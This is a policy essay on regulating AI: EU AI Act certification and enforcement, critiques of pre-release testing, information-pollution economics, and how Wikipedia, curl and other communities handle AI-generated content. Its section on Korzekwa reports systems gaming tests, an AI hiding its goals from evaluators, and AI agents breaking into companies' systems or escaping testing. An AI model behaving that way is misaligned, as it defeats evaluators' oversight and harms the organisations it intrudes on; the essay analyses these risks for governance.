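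The standard on quality management was ready first. It has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises its work, such as who is responsible for what and which records to keep. Risk management probably matters more to applicants, but the standard for it, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), only went out for consultation in draft in May. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as still under development.

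If the Lyon company sells even one copy of its software before December 2027, it can keep selling that version afterwards without certifying it, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption rewards companies for launching early, and it may discourage repairs. Retraining the software to treat parental leave fairly, for example, might count as a significant change and trigger the full certification procedure. Discrimination law would still apply if the company left the bias in place, but the applicant would again have to find out that something was wrong.

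### Duties for general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model has no single intended purpose, so the Act deals with it separately. Every provider has to document its model, inform the companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training content. Providers have further duties if a model poses systemic risk. Marcelin's examples of this risk are damage to democratic processes or to public and economic security. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

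None of these companies needs a certificate. As the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains, they must tell the Commission once they know that a model in development will be among the most advanced, but the Act doesn't make them wait for permission to release it. Once the postponed rules apply, the Lyon company will have to sign a declaration of conformity before selling its CV software, while the developer of the world's most capable model will not. The check before release is the developer's own evaluation. Many developers follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

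Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and order a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out, and it can do so wherever the company has its headquarters.

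The office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of the most advanced models extra questions about systemic risk. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than thirty.

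The Commission took a harder tone after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers over the summer. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such break-ins (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), though it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing.

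The office may not have enough people. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, about one for each company that received a request. The Omnibus adds to the office's work by putting it in charge of most systems that companies build on their own models, as well as the models themselves. For example, the office would supervise both ChatGPT and the model underneath it.

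### Medical devices that keep learning, and annual audits

A certificate for one version doesn't suit software that changes every month. American regulators have partly solved this problem for medical devices. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and how the changes could affect safety. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

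For software that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every three months on pictures from new cameras, provided that each new version still finds at least 90 per cent of the cases in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If a new version falls short, the old one stays in use. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and the original assessment covered don't count as substantial modifications.

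This works because everyone agrees on what the device is for, and doctors can establish which patients have the disease. A chatbot has no equivalent test set. Retraining that improves its medical answers might also make it flatter users more, and the new version would still pass under a plan that measured only medical accuracy.

A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who examines a whole company can look into things that a test of one model wouldn't reveal, such as whether managers overruled the safety team. But an annual audit doesn't delay any particular release, and a developer that releases a model every few months will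 release several between audits. The value of the audits will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. In financial auditing, the client pays, and auditors have sometimes been reluctant to upset a client.

### Can tests on a finished model show that it is safe?

Certification assumes that a developer builds a system, somebody tests it, and only a system that passes reaches the public. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues against relying on this process for advanced AI, because tests on a finished system don't reliably predict how it will behave later, and a dangerous system may do harm before anyone releases it.

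Korzekwa describes a simulated robot that OpenAI trained to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. In another example, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made simulated organisms copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, his program measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The copying rate held steady for a while and then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it.

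Volkswagen's diesel cars also performed better in emissions tests than on the road, but engineers had written the software that recognised the test, whereas nobody designed Ofria's organisms to cheat. Korzekwa expects an AI whose goals conflict with people's interests to have a reason to hide those goals, and a test it recognised would then show very little.

Korzekwa argues that a capable system might cause harm before release by copying itself over the internet, breaking into other computers or manipulating the people testing it. Product rules protect the public by giving a system influence only after it has passed its tests, so they don't help if the system takes influence without permission. Korzekwa was writing about the future, but *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's disclosure in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real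 companies during a cybersecurity test.

A defender of certification can reply that most faults aren't concealed. A competent tester would find how the Lyon company's software treats parental leave, for example. The Act also doesn't rely entirely on testing before sale. Providers must keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and some duties for the most advanced models begin during development. Korzekwa accepts part of this, writing that good governance may well include product-style rules alongside others, especially in the early years.

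There is still disagreement about what a regulator should do when no test can show whether a model is safe. If the maker has to prove safety and can't, a strict regulator will refuse approval, so Korzekwa's first argument supports tougher certification. The argument is a stronger objection to a system that allows a model to be sold once its developer has run the tests that happen to exist, which is closer to the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Korzekwa's point about harm before release is harder to answer, because even a perfect test comes too late if the model escapes during testing.

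### Do general systems fit product rules?

Leicht also objects that product rules leave nobody to weigh an AI system's harms against its benefits. The general knowledge and skill at explaining that make a model a good tutor can also make it useful to a criminal, and a developer can't easily prevent the harmful use while keeping the good one. Each group that AI affects sees its own part of the problem. Fraud investigators want fewer scams, unions want to protect jobs, and biosecurity experts want models to know less about pathogens. Each group can find sympathetic politicians, but the people who would benefit from a general improvement in AI have no lobby. Leicht thinks this has led to overlapping rules in the AI Act, where one system can fall under rules for general-purpose models, rules for risky uses and rules for its industry.

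Leicht also thinks product rules depend on a clear division between a developer who makes a tool and a user who directs it. That division breaks down when an agent works for many people at once or follows instructions so vague that its actions are hard to attribute to anyone. A company in a desperate race with its rivals might also release an unsafe model despite the rules and accept the penalty. Leicht expects the rules either to succeed and stifle the technology, or to prove unworkable and provoke a backlash that removes the useful protections too.

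The claim about trade-offs is too broad. Drug regulators approve medicines with serious side effects when the benefits are large enough, so checks before sale can take benefits into account. The AI Act also attaches its high-risk duties to particular uses, so the developer of a general model doesn't have to certify it for every job a customer might give it. A company willing to break product rules in a race would presumably also break the input-based rules that Leicht prefers.

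Leicht has a stronger case about overlapping rules, and the EU has partly conceded the point. The Omnibus moves machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to machinery law. It also requires the Commission to identify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, so that companies needn't do the same work twice. It is harder to judge whether the postponements are the backlash Leicht predicted. The official explanation is that standards were late, which suggests that the rules were difficult to put into practice, but the EU has kept the requirements and changed the dates.

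### Regulating data instead of outputs

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, criticise the Act for starting from possible harms and working backwards to precautions. They argue that a versatile system can do harm in too many ways to list, and that regulators should concentrate on a system's inputs, particularly the data it uses in operation.

They were writing about a draft of the Act that required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No one can guarantee this, because checking a dataset for errors requires already knowing the right answers. Websites also keep some text behind paywalls, and good data goes out of date. They also have little faith in human oversight, because a person can't review millions of decisions, may miss rare errors in a sample, and reacts too slowly to prevent some harms.

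Kretschmer and colleagues propose dividing liability according to the source of the data problem. If a country changes its number plates and a car park's camera stops reading them, the camera's developer should supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. For a chatbot that its developer keeps updating, the developer and the company that deploys it would share responsibility, because users can feed it misleading material. They would replace the Act's high-risk procedure for such systems with a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly. A developer could escape liability only by disclosing enough about its inputs.

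The final Act partly answers the complaint about data, because it requires datasets to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", given the system's purpose. The proposal's bigger problem is that a duty to correct unlawful results helps only if someone notices them. An applicant who never learns why the Lyon software rejected her can't ask for a correction. Regulators also can't predict how a model will behave just by knowing its training data, so someone still has to test the outputs. Even so, the focus on data draws attention to the fact that other people can change the material a system depends on, which is easy to miss when certifying a finished system.

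### What a certificate covers

Suppose the Lyon company completes its assessment in March 2028. The declaration then applies to version 3.1 of the software, which did well enough on the company's tests that month at ranking French-language applications for jobs in shops and call centres. The tests don't cover using the software to decide whom to dismiss. They may also stop being a good guide even if the software stays the same, for example if applicants start using chatbots to write their CVs or learn which phrases raise their scores. Because the March tests can't detect such changes, the company is supposed to catch them through monitoring.

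The assessment also doesn't measure what happens when many employers use the software. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of qualified applicants, the company can justify that figure, and a qualified person applies for ten jobs. If the ten employers use ten different tools whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If they all use the Lyon software and it gives her the same result every time, the chance is one in twenty. Among 100,000 qualified applicants, 5,000 would then be rejected everywhere they applied, and the error rate in the company's file would still be 5 per cent.

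## The argument that AI is a pollution and commons problem

A certificate covers one system, but some harms become apparent only when the output of AI systems is added up. Suppose a model makes a small factual mistake on 3 per cent of the pages it writes. It could pass any reasonable test, since plenty of human writers do worse. But if publishers use it to produce 10 million pages for the web, 300,000 of them will contain a mistake, and other writers and models will copy from them. People who see AI as a pollution problem want regulators to act on that total, even if every system meets its own standard.

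### Errors too small to sue over

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term "careless speech" for text that sounds confident but is subtly wrong, oversimplified or biased. They worry less about wild inventions, which readers tend to notice. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast (2025), Mittelstadt gives the example of a chatbot saying that Tom Hanks was in a film about Apollo 11. The film was about Apollo 13, and only someone who already knew that would spot the mistake. He also describes a researcher who searched Google for the average IQ in Ethiopia and got an AI-generated figure, stated confidently. The researcher recognised the number from a discredited, racist dataset, but most people searching for it wouldn't have.

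Wachter and colleagues reviewed the harms from speech that European law recognises, including harm to health, reputation, privacy, equality and public safety, and found that careless speech didn't fit cleanly into any of them. On the podcast, Wachter explains that the law developed to deal with people who lie to hurt or defraud somebody, and hardly anyone lies about subjects such as Tom Hanks films. The harm is a bit like litter in a forest, where one crisp packet does no measurable damage and gives no walker grounds to sue, but a million of them ruin the forest.

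Their remedy is a legal duty on the developers of general-purpose models to reduce careless speech, partly by drawing on a wider range of sources. The duty falls on the maker of an identifiable system, much like reducing litter by making manufacturers use less packaging. It could reduce errors per page, but it wouldn't stop a publisher from posting 50,000 unchecked pages.

Other writers make the comparison with pollution more directly. Acquier and Cossey (2025), in *Generative AI, Academic Deepfakes, and Epistemic Pollution*, use "epistemic pollution" for the damage that poor, misleading or fabricated information does to what a society knows. Their main example is a pseudo-scientific article with the AI model Grok 3 as a co-author. Hopke (2026), in *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, wants people to stop calling such material "slop", because the word covers both dancing cats and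 sexualised fake images of real people. She prefers "information pollution", in which she includes the platform algorithms that spread the material.

Terren similarly argues that a recommender system that shows people whatever keeps them watching can work as its engineers intended and still spread misinformation. Terren wants regulators to check whether the organisation using a system is ready to handle the risks and whether people can challenge its decisions.

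### Data pollution

The legal version of the argument is older than ChatGPT. Ben-Shahar's *Data Pollution* (2018) is about companies that collect personal data. Privacy law treats the people whose data is collected as the victims, but Ben-Shahar argues that much of the harm falls on others. For example, the fitness app Strava published a map of where its users exercised, and clusters of activity in remote places revealed the locations of secret American military sites. The soldiers had agreed to share their runs, and the main harm was to national security.

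He thinks this explains why people tell pollsters that they care deeply about data privacy and then give their data away for very little. Their behaviour would be consistent if they worried about what mass data collection does to elections, for example, but not much about what it does to them.

Ben-Shahar also explains why private law is poorly suited to such harm. People who fell ill from industrial smoke could rarely prove which factory was responsible, and victims of data misuse have the same difficulty. Contracts don't help, because the company and its customer both gain from the deal while someone outside it bears the loss. Even paying people for their data would only move money between the two parties who cause the pollution together. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that pays newspapers for training text may be treating them fairly, but the payment doesn't make the web more reliable.

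He proposes adapting three tools from environmental law: limits on how much data companies may collect, a tax on data, and liability for leaks, backed by compulsory insurance. He accepts that limits would also reduce the benefits of data and hold back innovation. Limits and taxes could carry over to generated text fairly easily. Liability for leaks fits less well, because a leak has a date and a source, while generated text makes the web worse gradually.

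### The externality in numbers

Hardin's argument about herders also applies to publishers. Suppose a generated page earns its publisher 10 but does a total of 15 in harm to the users of a shared pool of information, who spend time checking it and make wrong decisions. The users are the 1,000 publishers themselves, and they share the harm equally. A publisher who adds a page gains 10 and bears 15/1,000 = 0.015 in harm. Each publisher is therefore 9.985 better off by adding a page, so everybody publishes.

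Each publisher also loses 0.015 for every page that the other 999 add. Once all 1,000 pages are up, each publisher has earned 10 and lost 15, so together they are 5,000 worse off than if nobody had published. A publisher who stops gives up 10 to save 0.015, so nobody has a reason to stop alone. Hardin summed up this problem as "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", and many readers concluded that only private ownership or an outside authority could prevent the ruin.

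The standard correction goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that governments could tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. Here the tax would be 14.985 per page, or about 15. A page that earns 10 would then no longer be worth publishing, but a page that earns 40 would be. A ban would stop both, though the pool's users shouldn't want to stop the second page, because it is worth more than the harm it does them.

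To set the charge, the regulator has to know how much harm one more page does. An average isn't good enough, because pages differ. Suppose half of them do 2 in harm to the pool and half do 28, so that the average is still 15, and the regulator charges 15 for each. Publishers won't publish a page that would earn 10 and do 2 in harm, which forgoes a net gain of 8. They will publish a page that earns 20 and does 28 in harm, because they keep 5 after paying the charge, and this causes a net loss of 8.

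The regulator also needs a quantity it can measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes misinformation among the social harms of AI but explains that a tax needs a measurable base. Meters record how much electricity data centres use, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on that use, but there is no equivalent measure of misleading pages. A government could instead tax tokens or computing power, but a careful translation of a medical leaflet may use as much of both as a page of spam. Publishers could also move abroad and still reach the same readers.

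Faivre and Cen nevertheless favour taxing AI in some form. Governments already know how to collect taxes, and the money could pay for inspectors even if the rate is too low to change anyone's behaviour. That is a good argument for raising revenue from AI companies, but it doesn't show that a tax would make the web more reliable.

### A model of a polluted information market

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) turns the argument into a full economic model. The model has many content producers, a monopoly platform, and consumers who differ in how much it costs them to check a claim. The platform first decides how strictly to moderate and how prominently to show good and bad content. Producers then decide what to make. Finally, consumers see a rough signal of each item's quality and choose whether to pay for a proper check. In the "polluted information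 equilibrium", no participant can do better by changing only their own choices, although all would be better off with less bad content.

The model depends on the assumption that AI can replace skilled workers in making low-quality content but can only assist them in making high-quality content. Cheaper AI therefore helps producers of low-quality content more. With the model's formula and baseline settings, a 40 per cent fall in the price of AI cuts the cost of low-quality content by about 37 per cent and of high-quality content by about 12 per cent.

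Three market failures result. Producers of bad content ignore the harm it does to consumers and public trust. The platform earns money from attention, so it may moderate too little and promote bad content too much. Consumers check claims too little, because someone who exposes a false claim helps every later reader but gets nothing for it.

The platform matters so much because the model measures pollution by what people see:

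pollution = *aL*(1 − *m*)*L* / [*aH* × *H* + *aL*(1 − *m*)*L*]

where *H* and *L* are the amounts of high- and low-quality content, *aH* and *aL* are how strongly the platform promotes each, and *m* is the share of bad content that it removes. Suppose there are 100 good pages and 900 bad ones. If the platform promotes them equally and removes nothing, pollution is 90 per cent. If it removes half the bad pages and promotes good ones 20 times as strongly, pollution falls to 450/2,450, or about 18 per cent, although producers are making as much rubbish as before.

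Zhang and Zhang match a policy to each failure. A tax on low-quality content would equal the harm it does to consumers and to trust. Provenance rules would require information about where content came from, so that consumers get a better signal without checking everything themselves. A fiduciary duty would make the platform give some weight to the public's interests:

(1 − *α*) × profit + *α* × (value of good content − harm from bad content)

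Regulators would choose a value of *α* between 0, where the platform pursues only profit, and 1, where it pursues only the public interest. They would also raise the tax whenever an "information pollution index" went above its target, and lower it when the index fell.

The simulation gives this package only modest support. It has 100 producers and 300 consumers, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose its settings instead of estimating them from real platforms. Without any policy, welfare was 78.05 and pollution was 0.774. A joint policy raised welfare by 2.3 per cent, the most of any option, but it lowered pollution only to 0.753 and reduced trust. A technological intervention cut pollution much further, to 0.596. The comparison gives no margins of error, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

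The simulation also doesn't test the tax that the theory recommends. As a proxy, it gives the platform a larger share of advertising revenue, which takes money from good producers as well as bad ones. None of the listed scenarios tests a fiduciary duty alone. Part of the index's strong correlation with welfare (−0.839) is built in, because lost welfare is one of the index's four components.

The assumption about quality may already be out of date. If AI can produce new mathematics that experts value, as Williams acknowledges, cheaper AI also lowers the cost of some very good content. The model also leaves out training, so polluted text in the model harms its readers but doesn't affect later AI systems.

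The same two researchers have since published a more positive result in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026). In the baseline, the arrival of AI more than triples total welfare, from 0.264 to 0.952, because cheap content reaches people who couldn't previously afford any. The share of consumers who buy something rises from 14.4 to 48.2 per cent. However, only about 18 per cent of the original human creators survive in a longer simulation. More AI content lowers total welfare only if consumers are highly sensitive to the extra noise, and that sensitivity is another number the researchers chose.

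The 2026 model has its own formula for the ideal charge:

charge = *βη* / (1 + *ηD*)

where *D* is the volume of AI content, *β* is how much noise bothers consumers and *η* sets the scale. If *β* is 2 and *η* is 1, the charge is 2 when there is hardly any AI content and 1 when *D* reaches 1. It falls because the model assumes that each extra page does less harm in a market that is already noisy. The opposite could easily be true. If search engines cope well up to some point and then start to fail, the charge should rise as that point approaches. A regulator would have to find out which is right before setting any rate.

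### Do Ostrom's principles hold for the web?

The open web resembles Hardin's ungoverned pasture more than the well-run pastures Ostrom documented. Garrido-Merchán applies Ostrom's eight design principles to the resources that go into AI, and the table shows how they apply to the web.

| Ostrom's principle | Does it hold for the open web? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | No. Anyone can publish, and anyone with a crawler can copy most of what others publish. |
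| Rules that suit local conditions and ask users to contribute as well as take | Mostly no. A recipe blog and a drug reference need different rules, and companies can collect text without giving anything back. |
| Users can help change the rules | Partly. Technical standards bodies are fairly open, but search and social media companies decide what people see. |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly. Search companies look for spam, but they answer to their shareholders. |
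| Penalties that start small and increase | Partly. A search engine can demote a site before removing it, but the owner can open another under a new name. |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Mostly no. A procedure exists for disputes over domain names, but not for pages that are merely bad. |
| Governments respect users' right to organise | Mostly yes, although competition law may limit publishers who bargain or block crawlers together. |
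| Several layers of organisation, each dealing with problems at its own scale | Partly. Sites, hosts, search engines and standards bodies form layers, but nobody coordinates them on the quality of text. |

The missing boundary causes many of the other problems. A community can't punish an outsider who never joined, or ask a company to contribute when the company can take the text anyway. Where something does work, a search company is often responsible, and its users have no vote on how it ranks pages.

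For AI, it may be more practical to draw the boundary around a collection of training text, one of the resources Garrido-Merchán has in mind. The collection's keepers could refuse unchecked pages and require developers who use it to help pay for checking. This would protect later models better than it would protect readers, who would still have to search the rest of the web. Copying the features of long-lived institutions also doesn't guarantee that a new one will last.

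### Is bad text really like smoke?

Limits on AI-generated content, unlike limits on soot, can interfere with people's right to publish. Goth (2025), in *AI-Generated Content and the Pollution of the Information Sphere*, concludes that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, can cover AI-generated content that is attributable to a human or that contributes to public debate. Governments may still restrict such content if a law provides for the restriction, its aim is legitimate and it is necessary in a democratic society.

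A tax on low-quality content has a serious problem because an official would have to decide which content is low-quality, and a government could classify its critics as polluters. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge the danger of censorship and of unequal enforcement. A tax that ignores content isn't automatically safe either. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

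Supporters of the pollution view can reply that a rule may limit volume without judging opinions. For instance, a platform could limit each account to 50 pages a day, whether or not what it posts is true. American courts are generally more tolerant of rules that apply regardless of what speech is about. Goth, however, finds that in Europe it is easier to justify restricting content for its poor quality than for its quantity. She thinks the problem of quantity needs a broader, systemic solution. A rule written to satisfy American judges might therefore be hard to defend in Europe, and vice versa.

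A platform could also leave AI text alone and help readers find human work. Zhang and Zhang suggest a label for verified humans as an alternative to their tax. The label would raise fewer free-speech problems, but it would only prove that a person controls the account, and that person could still paste in a chatbot's answer.

The web also had spam, lies and automated accounts long before ChatGPT, so it was never the clean environment that the word "pollution" implies. Hopke cites an estimate that bots wrote 43.9 per cent of social posts on Twitter before the 2020 US presidential election. Judgements of quality change too. According to IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), a report from Columbia University, people often come to value what critics first dismissed as trash, such as tabloids, memes and reality TV. Some users have nevertheless picked their own baseline. Mittelstadt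 mentions a browser extension that limits Google searches to results from before AI text became widespread.

Environmental regulators can decide what a river's water is for, such as drinking or swimming, and test whether it is good enough, without knowing what the river was like before people arrived. A regulator could do the same for information by collecting 500 medical questions with well-established answers and searching for them every three months. If the top result were right for 450 questions one year and 380 the next, the information supply would have become worse for that purpose, whatever the web was like in 2015. The test wouldn't measure the quality of information about poetry or politics, where people disagree about the right answer, and regulators couldn't tell from it whether AI text caused the fall.

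Finally, synthetic text often benefits people, while smoke almost never does. A model can translate a leaflet about epilepsy into a language that has few medical writers, which helps later readers and models. In the earlier example, a page that brings other people a benefit of 20 should get a subsidy of 20, not a charge of 15. Ben-Shahar considers this objection for personal data. He answers that companies have enough reason to provide the benefits because they can usually charge for them, while nobody pays for the harm. That answer is less convincing for free text on the web, whose writers may earn nothing however many people it helps.

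Information pollution is therefore better defined by its effect than by whether AI wrote it. Human spam would then count as pollution, but an accurate AI translation wouldn't. However, somebody would have to judge each page by what it says, and free-speech law restricts governments most when they judge speech by its content.

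## How shared spaces are protected from AI-generated content

Wikipedia's volunteer editors can judge a page by its content without raising the free-speech problem that a government would, because nobody has a right to publish there. Editors of the English edition have restricted AI text in stages. In August 2025 they let administrators delete certain AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, they did this because people could produce bogus articles faster than editors could remove them.

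Wikipedia editors adopted a broader rule in March 2026. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that the earlier guideline only barred generating whole new articles, while the new one also covers text added to existing articles. Editors may still use a model to polish their own writing or to translate from another language's Wikipedia, if they check the result. Other language editions have their own rules. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that almost two-thirds of participants in a German Wikipedia vote backed a comprehensive ban.

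Any editor can enforce English Wikipedia's rule by undoing an edit that breaks it. The policy sets no particular penalty, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026), repeated misuse counts as disruptive editing, which can lead to a temporary suspension and then a permanent ban, with a right of appeal. Ostrom found the same progression from mild to harsh penalties in long-lived commons. Editors need more evidence than a suspicious writing style before they punish anyone, according to the policy text in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

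### What checking costs Wikipedia

Wiki Education is a non-profit that trains about 19 per cent of English Wikipedia's new active editors. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, it describes running 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking those articles by hand. Only 7 per cent had made-up sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the claims. Repairing the articles took far longer than writing them probably had.

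From autumn 2025, Wiki Education used an AI-text detector to check participants' edits almost as they made them. Participants got an automatic email when the detector flagged their text, and staff removed flagged passages from live articles. Only 5 per cent of participants put flagged text into live articles that term, compared with about 25 per cent projected from the earlier trend. The difference is encouraging, but the 25 per cent is an extrapolation and there was no comparison group. Some participants may also have learned to disguise AI-generated text. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that flagged text has fallen to just above 10 per cent of what students add, most of it in drafts and exercises. It also acknowledges that nobody at Wiki Education has a good way to measure what the detector misses.

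The rules also have a social downside. In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors described other members quickly removing suspected AI text. One said that nobody knew exactly what "using LLMs" meant, so people might assume that a contributor who used a model for help had pasted in its output without reading it.

Even an editor who writes every word can bring in AI-generated text by citing it. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (November 2026) reported that Wikipedia had found more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 French-language news sites that the news outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. Those sites make up more than a tenth of the about 20,000 on Next's full list.

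### curl and the flood of bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data, and phones, cars and televisions all contain copies of it. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. By January 2026 its few maintainers were getting so many worthless AI-written reports that they ended the payments. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* mentions seven submissions in one 16-hour period.

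Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had tried gentler rules first. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he added a form asking people who submitted reports to declare any use of AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but a banned person could open a new account the next day. He also tried shaming them publicly, which worked a little.

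By April the worthless reports had stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on his blog, Stenberg put the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 per cent, about the same as before AI or slightly higher. Better models seem to have caused most of this improvement, rather than curl's decision to stop paying for reports. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, also told him they were seeing the same trend.

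The better reports were more tiring than the bad ones because the maintainers couldn't ignore them. Stenberg wrote later in the year that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time. In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes how they rested and returned to work they had neglected. Stenberg ignored the one report that reached him by private email. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, though he doubted it, and he expected a backlog of reports in August.

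The relief was temporary. Since 26 October, curl has handled its less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help assess and fix them. Attackers can now read about these flaws sooner, which Stenberg accepts in order to keep the project going. Ten days later, the AI company Anthropic, whose scanning service curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one proposed a fix that would have created the flaw it described.

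A ban on AI-assisted reports would have spared the maintainers much of this work, but it would also have kept out the report of one of the worst flaws in curl in years, which an Anthropic researcher found with the same service. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. curl's problem began as pollution and has become congestion. The reports are now mostly accurate, but there are too few people to read them, so a rule against bad reports can't do much to help.

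### A preprint server and a question-and-answer site

Scientists post papers on arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators check that each submission belongs there. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. AI had made such papers easy to write without new research, and hundreds were arriving every month. Moderators now only need to see proof of acceptance, so they don't have to decide whether a model wrote a survey. The rule also makes honest authors wait months for a journal's decision before they can post.

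Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, banned AI-written answers within a week of ChatGPT's release in 2022. Its volunteer moderators had found thousands of answers that looked right but were often wrong. In 2023 the company that owns the site told moderators to stop suspending people based on detectors and guesswork, because it believed the suspensions were driving away innocent users. Many moderators went on strike for about two months, until the two sides agreed on what would count as evidence of AI use.

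The ban couldn't make people keep asking questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it, and estimates that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of the chatbot's release. Questions put to a chatbot leave no page for the next person to find, so a community can keep out all AI text and still lose its supply of human text.

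### Who may copy the text

Many sites also try to control who collects their text. The oldest tool is robots.txt, a file at the top level of a website that lists crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and the parts of the site each should not visit. Crawlers are supposed to read the file first and follow it, but nothing forces them to. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

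Robots.txt has more force in Europe. Copyright law there lets publishers opt out of commercial text mining in a machine-readable form, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have promised to follow robots.txt. But the file can't stop a crawler whose name the site owner doesn't know. It was also designed only to list which pages a crawler may visit, with no standard way to allow search but refuse AI training. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has been working on a vocabulary for such preferences. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that a group of publishers and technology companies launched in 2025, lets a site set licence terms and prices.

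Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but other tools can block their access. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began testing a system that charges crawlers for access in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server replies with a price and the web's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler's operator has agreed to pay, the crawler repeats the request and accepts the price, and Cloudflare charges the operator and pays the site. The crawler has to prove its identity with a digital signature so that nobody else can run up charges in its operator's name.

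Large sites can negotiate directly with AI companies. Wikipedia's text is free to reuse, so the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, sells fast and reliable access to it. In June 2026 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that several large technology companies had signed deals, and that the site was starting to block misbehaving crawlers. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) also reports his complaint that serving millions of automated requests is expensive, while human traffic has fallen by 8 per cent. These payments can support the people who maintain the text, but they don't help small sites whose content AI companies don't need enough to pay for.

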